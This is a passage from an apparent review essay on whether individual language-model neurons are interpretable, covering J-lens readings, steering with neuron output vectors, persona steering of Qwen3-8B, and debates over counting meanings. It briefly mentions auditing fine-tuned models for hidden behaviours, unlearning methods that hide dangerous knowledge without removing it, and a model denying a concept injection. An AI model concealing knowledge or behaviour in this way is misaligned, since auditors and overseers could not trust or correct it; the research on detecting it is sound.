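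The judge also predicted the neuron's activation on each token, and these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best achievable repair lowers it by 0.008, a score of 73% means that the predicted activations lower it by about 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage. Unlike a correlation, this score counts errors only if they affect the model, but the test covers only the range where the neuron is strongly active.

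In the most striking test, the judge wrote text designed to activate the neuron, and the neuron fired more strongly than it had anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. A vague description would seldom be enough to achieve this. But the test covers only the neuron's strongest activations, and someone could know exactly how to produce those without knowing everything else that activates the neuron.

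Tigges and colleagues report that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. If that is right, a description can be useful even if it fails on most of the tokens where the neuron activates at all.

### Reading a neuron by what it writes

All these descriptions start with what makes a neuron fire, whereas Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, started with its effect. Even a neuron with a hundred different triggers always writes along the line given by its output vector *w*.

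To find out what *w* means, one could compare it directly with the model's final matrix, which turns the stream into scores for words. But later layers transform what earlier ones write. Shone and Dunlap therefore used the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced as a way to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains how it works. One nudges the stream at some layer, records how the final layer moves, and averages the response over many texts. The result is a matrix *J* for that layer. With *U* as the final matrix, the scores for a neuron are

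> *UJw*

Suppose a neuron writes (1, 0) to a two-dimensional stream, and the final matrix scores the word "John" along (0, 1). Comparing the two directly gives a score of 0. But if later layers typically turn a change of (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9), the J-lens gives "John" a score of 0.9.

The "John" neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is a good example of why neurons are a useful unit of analysis. Its triggers include the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds a positive multiple of −*w* to the residual stream, where *w* is the neuron's output vector and −*w* promotes "John".

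The two approaches should agree for many neurons. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compared the directions that neurons read with those they write in 12 language models. A large share of neurons changed the same concept they detected. Neurons that added more of the concept were the most common kind in the early-middle layers, while those that removed it became more common in later layers. A description of what triggers such a neuron would identify the concept it affects, but not whether the neuron adds or removes it.

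Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron writes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer, but this estimate depends on the J-lens finding the concepts. Viswanath quotes the lens's creators as saying it accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. Viswanath split concept vectors in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into the part the lens captures and the remainder, then injected only the remainder. The model denied noticing anything, but the injection strongly raised the probability of the concept's word, so activity the lens misses can affect the output. The lens probably also misses the entropy neurons described earlier, because they change the model's confidence without favouring any particular word.

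The study also answers an older objection, that concepts seem to change their representation from one layer to the next. If so, two neurons in different layers could write the same vector and mean different things. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This makes sense because every layer adds to the same running sum. This consistency also makes circuits easier to read, because researchers can compare a neuron in layer 10 with one in layer 20 without first translating between the layers.

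### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Comparing neurons with tools that researchers train for a purpose is a good test of whether neurons are useful units. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their strongest examples, descriptions and J-lens readings, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The chosen neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but not better than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, their output vectors worked about as well as vectors from trained methods for steering, which means adding a vector to the stream to change the model's behaviour.

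The difference makes sense if a neuron's output is more consistent in meaning than the inputs that activate it. Adding the output vector of the "John" neuron should promote "John" wherever it is added, but an alarm that used the same neuron to detect password cracking would also go off whenever someone discussed the Gospels.

The *Neuron Persona Library* steered Qwen3-8B with each of the model's 442,368 neurons. For each neuron, it added the output vector to the residual stream in both directions and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as "a smallpox virus" when steered with one neuron from layer 7.

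This doesn't mean that Qwen has a smallpox-virus neuron. The pushes were between half and 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream at that layer, which is very large for one neuron. Random vectors of the same length might also produce many strange personalities, so the library would be much more informative if it included that comparison. Shone and Dunlap's result is stronger evidence because they chose the neurons for a specific effect and compared them with other methods.

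### Unusual text and weak activations

The blogger testingthewaters (2026) objects in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an explanation is valuable for understanding situations nobody has seen before. Researchers wanted to reverse-engineer language models partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour, and descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail in those situations. testingthewaters suggests testing explanations on harder text, including random patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. The blogger also proposes that an explanation of the model should be more informative than reading the prompt.

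Two results partly answer this objection. Detecting harmful text is closer to what a safety researcher needs than detecting Colorado, and Tigges and colleagues' judge model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a very large sample. But neither experiment involved a model doing something new. A fair test would be to write the descriptions using ordinary text, then check them on the unusual kinds without changing them.

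The same problem applies to weak activations. Tigges and colleagues justify concentrating on strong ones by showing that removing the weak ones raises the loss by only 2.9%, but that figure is an average over ordinary text. Suppose the weak activations were essential on one token in 1,000, and removing them doubled the loss there. The average would rise by about 0.1%, which would be easy to miss. If those tokens were the ones where a model decided whether to deceive someone, the average would be the wrong measure. Researchers could report how the increase in loss is distributed over tokens and examine the worst cases.

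### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

Even if every neuron were readable, describing them one by one might not explain complicated behaviour. For example, someone could describe each part of the network that learned modular addition as a wave over the numbers and still not realise that the network was adding angles.

Neuron circuits already have this problem on easy tasks. When Arora and colleagues also included the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80% on the choice of verb. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They propose grouping the neurons and describing the groups automatically, and have since built a system that does this.

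CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, thinks the problem is more fundamental, because researchers lack a clear account of what a computation in a neural network is or where one circuit ends and another begins. If so, better descriptions of neurons won't be enough. But this objection applies to the whole field, not just to neurons. The autoencoder circuits for subject-verb agreement weren't any smaller than the neuron circuits, and they included an error term that nobody could interpret. Neurons also don't have to be learned separately, so researchers can follow the same units throughout a model's training without fitting a new dictionary at every stage. Arora and colleagues ask only that anyone who proposes a new learned dictionary compare it with neurons first, which recent work on circuits had not properly done.

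### A handful of open models

Most of the detailed evidence comes from a few models that anyone can download. Arora and colleagues worked mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the "John" neuron comes from the same family, and the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one Qwen model. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. inneratom-ai tested 23 models, but measured only how many neurons they need, not whether those neurons are readable. testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the methods work on the labs' private architectures, but considers it reasonable to expect that some of the methods will.

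The fact that the models are recent could matter more than how many there are. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons and mixture-of-experts layers have made networks sparser, which would mean that neurons have become easier to use since researchers gave up on them. If so, the 2023 finding that GPT-2's neurons were unreadable may be correct for GPT-2 but not apply to newer models.

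## Whether one meaning per unit is a coherent goal

Claims that neurons are readable, like the older claims that they aren't, usually depend on how many meanings each neuron has. Counting meanings requires first deciding what counts as one. Suppose a unit like Cammarata's Titanic neuron has an average activation of 10 on passages about the Titanic, 3 on passages about sea voyages and 2 on passages about steam engines. It has one meaning if activations below 5 don't count. If they do, it has three, or one if "travel in the age of steam" counts as a single meaning.

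Existing definitions leave these choices open. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each produce large activations in it, and changing those activations affects the behaviour associated with both. This definition is stricter than most because it requires a causal effect, but it doesn't specify when two concepts count as distinct or how large an activation must be.

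A numerical score has the same problem. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, divide a neuron's activation on its strongest feature by the sum of its activations on all features:

> *r* = largest *a*ⱼ / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …)

The Titanic unit scores 10/15, or 0.67, with three features, and 1 if we merge them into one. Jermyn and colleagues knew which features to use because they had invented them for their toy networks, but nobody has a list of a language model's features. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) notes that existing scores need either external concept labels or an external model to judge which inputs are similar, and proposes a score that needs neither.

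Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, accept that the choice is unavoidable and define monosemanticity only for a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail. On this view, the claim "the Titanic unit is monosemantic" is incomplete without that set.

### Why similarity can't decide

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that counting shared properties can't justify grouping the Titanic with sea voyages rather than with a recipe for tiramisu. If belonging to any set counts as a property, *n* things have 2ⁿ properties among them, and any two things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of them. With four passages, about the Titanic, a voyage, a steam engine and tiramisu, there are 16 possible sets, and every pair of passages appears together in four, so by this count the Titanic has as much in common with tiramisu as with the voyage.

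Most of these properties are useless, but we need a reason to ignore them. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made a similar point in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), observing that plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms and can both be dropped. They argued that similarity is too flexible to hold a category together, and that people rely on theories of how its members are related. For example, someone who knows that steam engines drove the Titanic can see why the two belong together.

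Tigges and colleagues cite Murphy and Medin in arguing that responses may look unrelated until one understands the computation behind them. But a person with enough background knowledge can invent a theory to connect almost anything, so a good theory should predict new cases. "Travel in the age of steam" predicts that the unit will respond to paddle steamers and railway stations, while the list of three topics does not predict a response to railway stations. If the unit doesn't respond to them, the unifying theory is probably wrong.

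### The shortest adequate description

One way to make this trade-off measurable is to count the bits needed to describe when the unit fires. Suppose we have 1,024 passages and a vocabulary of 16,384 concepts. Naming a concept takes log₂ 16,384 = 14 bits, and identifying a passage for which the description is wrong takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The unit fires on six passages about the Titanic, five about other voyages and five about steam engines. "Travel in the age of steam" covers all 16, but also two railway passages on which the unit is silent. Ignoring the few bits needed to say how many names and corrections follow, the totals are:

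| Description | Names | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Titanic | 14 bits | 100 bits | 114 bits |
| The Titanic, sea voyages and steam engines | 42 bits | 0 bits | 42 bits |
| Travel in the age of steam | 14 bits | 20 bits | 34 bits |

The unit has one meaning by this standard, but only by a small margin. With a third silent railway passage, the last total would be 44 bits and the unit would have three meanings. If we ignored weak activations, "the Titanic" would be a perfect description at 14 bits.

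We could also invent a word for exactly those 16 passages, but a fair count would include the 42 bits needed to define it. The word would then make the total description longer if only one unit uses it (56 bits instead of 42), but shorter if two units do (70 instead of 84). This gives us a principled reason to prefer categories that we can use repeatedly.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use description length to choose between sparse autoencoders. If *L* of an autoencoder's *D* latents are active on a token, and each strength takes *B* bits, the description takes at most about

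> *L*(*B* + log₂ *D*)

bits. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this is 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the cost as 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied two numbers that their formula adds, and the correct figure is about 2,006. The ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest description, though it loses some information and the other two don't.

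The same principle can determine when a combination should have its own unit. Suppose sea voyages and steam engines each appear in 10% of passages, and we encode each unit separately. If the topics are independent, two units take 0.94 bits per passage, while three units (voyages only, engines only and both) take 0.95. If half of the passages about voyages also mention steam engines, two units still take 0.94 bits, but three take only 0.86. "Steamship voyage" might therefore need its own unit in a collection of Victorian letters but not in modern travel writing. A penalty on the number of active units would favour a unit for the combination in both cases, which is one cause of feature splitting.

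Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes. Sparser ones had latents for nearly whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments. They still had to choose how much error to allow. A short description may also be hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar measure, based on total information, and found that it generally didn't track how interpretable the latents seemed. Some autoencoders with hundreds of active latents had lower totals than sparser ones.

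Automated systems that describe units need a practical rule for counting meanings. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) flags a unit as polysemantic if two or more clearly different descriptions pass its thresholds and none matches or beats another on every measure. For the Titanic unit, "the Titanic" might be more precise and "travel in the age of steam" more complete, so the system could report two meanings when it had found only one, described at two levels of detail.

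### Causal roles and later layers

Tigges and colleagues count a neuron's causal roles by sorting its activations into modes, which makes the result depend less on human vocabulary. But counting by causes and counting by effects can give different results. Suppose passages about the Titanic, voyages and steam engines activate a unit through different earlier neurons, but its output promotes the word "boat" in all three cases. The unit has three roles if we count by causes and one if we count by effects. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron is a real example of a unit with several triggers and one effect.

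Another test is whether later layers treat the cases alike. Researchers could remove the unit's activation in each kind of passage and compare how the later activations change. The difficulty is deciding how far to follow the effects. A neuron always writes along the same line, so its immediate effect differs only in size and sign. By that standard, no neuron could have more than one meaning per pole. Further on, the effects can diverge. Suppose a later neuron computes

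> ReLU(*a* + *s* − 1)

where *a* is 1 when the Titanic unit is active and *s* is 1 when the passage mentions a ship. In a passage about a ship, removing the Titanic unit changes the result from 1 to 0. In one about a steam engine on land, the result is 0 either way. Later neurons combine many inputs, so almost every neuron will have slightly different effects in different passages, and researchers must decide how large a difference counts. This test is still the most promising for features without names, because it requires no description of the inputs at all.

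### Training networks to have simpler units

Some researchers have tried to make networks monosemantic instead of sorting out the meanings afterwards. One attempt changed the nonlinearity to softmax linear units. Jermyn and colleagues instead changed how training begins. Their main toy networks received 512 rare features compressed into 64 numbers, and had to recover the features using 1,024 ReLU neurons. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if its score *r* was above 0.999, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

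Changing only the learning rate produced networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In one of them, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. Jermyn and colleagues then started the neurons with a constant of about −1, which kept them from firing at first, then gradually decayed and let them fire. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, with no loss of accuracy. About 65 polysemantic neurons remained, which together mostly provided a rough linear estimate of the features.

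This training method worked best with more neurons than features. Networks with 256 to 512 neurons did slightly worse when trained this way, and when the researchers removed connections to save computation, the loss rose substantially. Language models may have far more features than neurons, so the extra neurons could require a lot of computation.

Language models also have a different training objective, which can favor neurons that mix features. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next token perfectly when A is present, but otherwise three tokens are equally likely, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two tokens are equally likely in every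 case, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss even though there is no superposition.

They also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable. They concluded that changes to the architecture can't make language models fully monosemantic. However, the neuron in their example has one effect, predicting "A or B", so it is polysemantic in what activates it but not in its output.

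Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead restricted the weights. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything outside the circuit held at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

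One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, using 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, and a second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Tests confirmed this, and similarly capable ordinary models made the same mistake.

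The explanation predicted a failure that the researchers could test, which is impressive evidence of understanding. However, they had hand-picked circuits that looked simple, and they spent about a day on each. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and it remains difficult to scale them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

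Only some of the nodes in the string circuit had exactly one meaning across all the training text, and in harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes. The main measure of success was the number of connections in a circuit, so nobody had to decide whether the neuron for single and double quotes has two meanings or just one, "type of quote".

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers are individually interpretable, which was not true of an ordinary model. The paper also counts zeros as trivially interpretable. In a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000, the zeros alone would make 99.9% of the weights count as interpretable, so the fraction of nonzero weights that are interpretable is more informative.

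Researchers also disagree about whether monosemantic units make a model more capable or less. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites one group that improved performance by reducing monosemanticity and another that found a positive correlation between monosemanticity and a model's capacity.

### A matter of degree, or a word to drop

The goal is easier to defend as a matter of degree. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 25% of the tokens on which the latent was barely active and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. Since Arabic is only 0.13% of the training text, even the weakest activations were strong evidence of Arabic. These figures are much more informative to someone who wants to use the latent than the label "monosemantic" or "polysemantic" would be. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) similarly gives each unit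 a polysemanticity score and, if needed, several descriptions.

Measuring interpretability by degree can still mislead when researchers average over units. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found that the latents that contributed most to the activations were systematically less interpretable than the rest. In dictionaries of thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation. An average that weights every latent equally would therefore make an autoencoder look more interpretable than the latents that contribute most to its activations.

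The alternative is to judge explanations by what they let people predict and control, instead of counting meanings. Cammarata thinks little in interpretability depends on what counts as one thing, such as whether to combine similar idioms in two languages. In Cammarata's view, why things share a neuron matters much more. Tigges and colleagues go further in practice. They describe neurons mainly by their function and treat the similarity of the texts that activate them as secondary.

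Several uses of neurons don't require a count. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models and to study "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

But prediction alone is too easy a standard, because a long enough list of triggers can predict any unit. Zhang and Wang point out that a unit with five unrelated meanings can score as well as a unit with one if its description mentions all five. They therefore limit the description's length. The limit still leaves open how many meanings to allow, but researchers can vary it and report the results. For the Titanic unit, they could report how well the best descriptions of three, ten and thirty words predict its strong and weak activations. Someone building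 a shipwreck alarm could then see how many false alarms to expect from steam engines, without deciding whether the unit is monosemantic.
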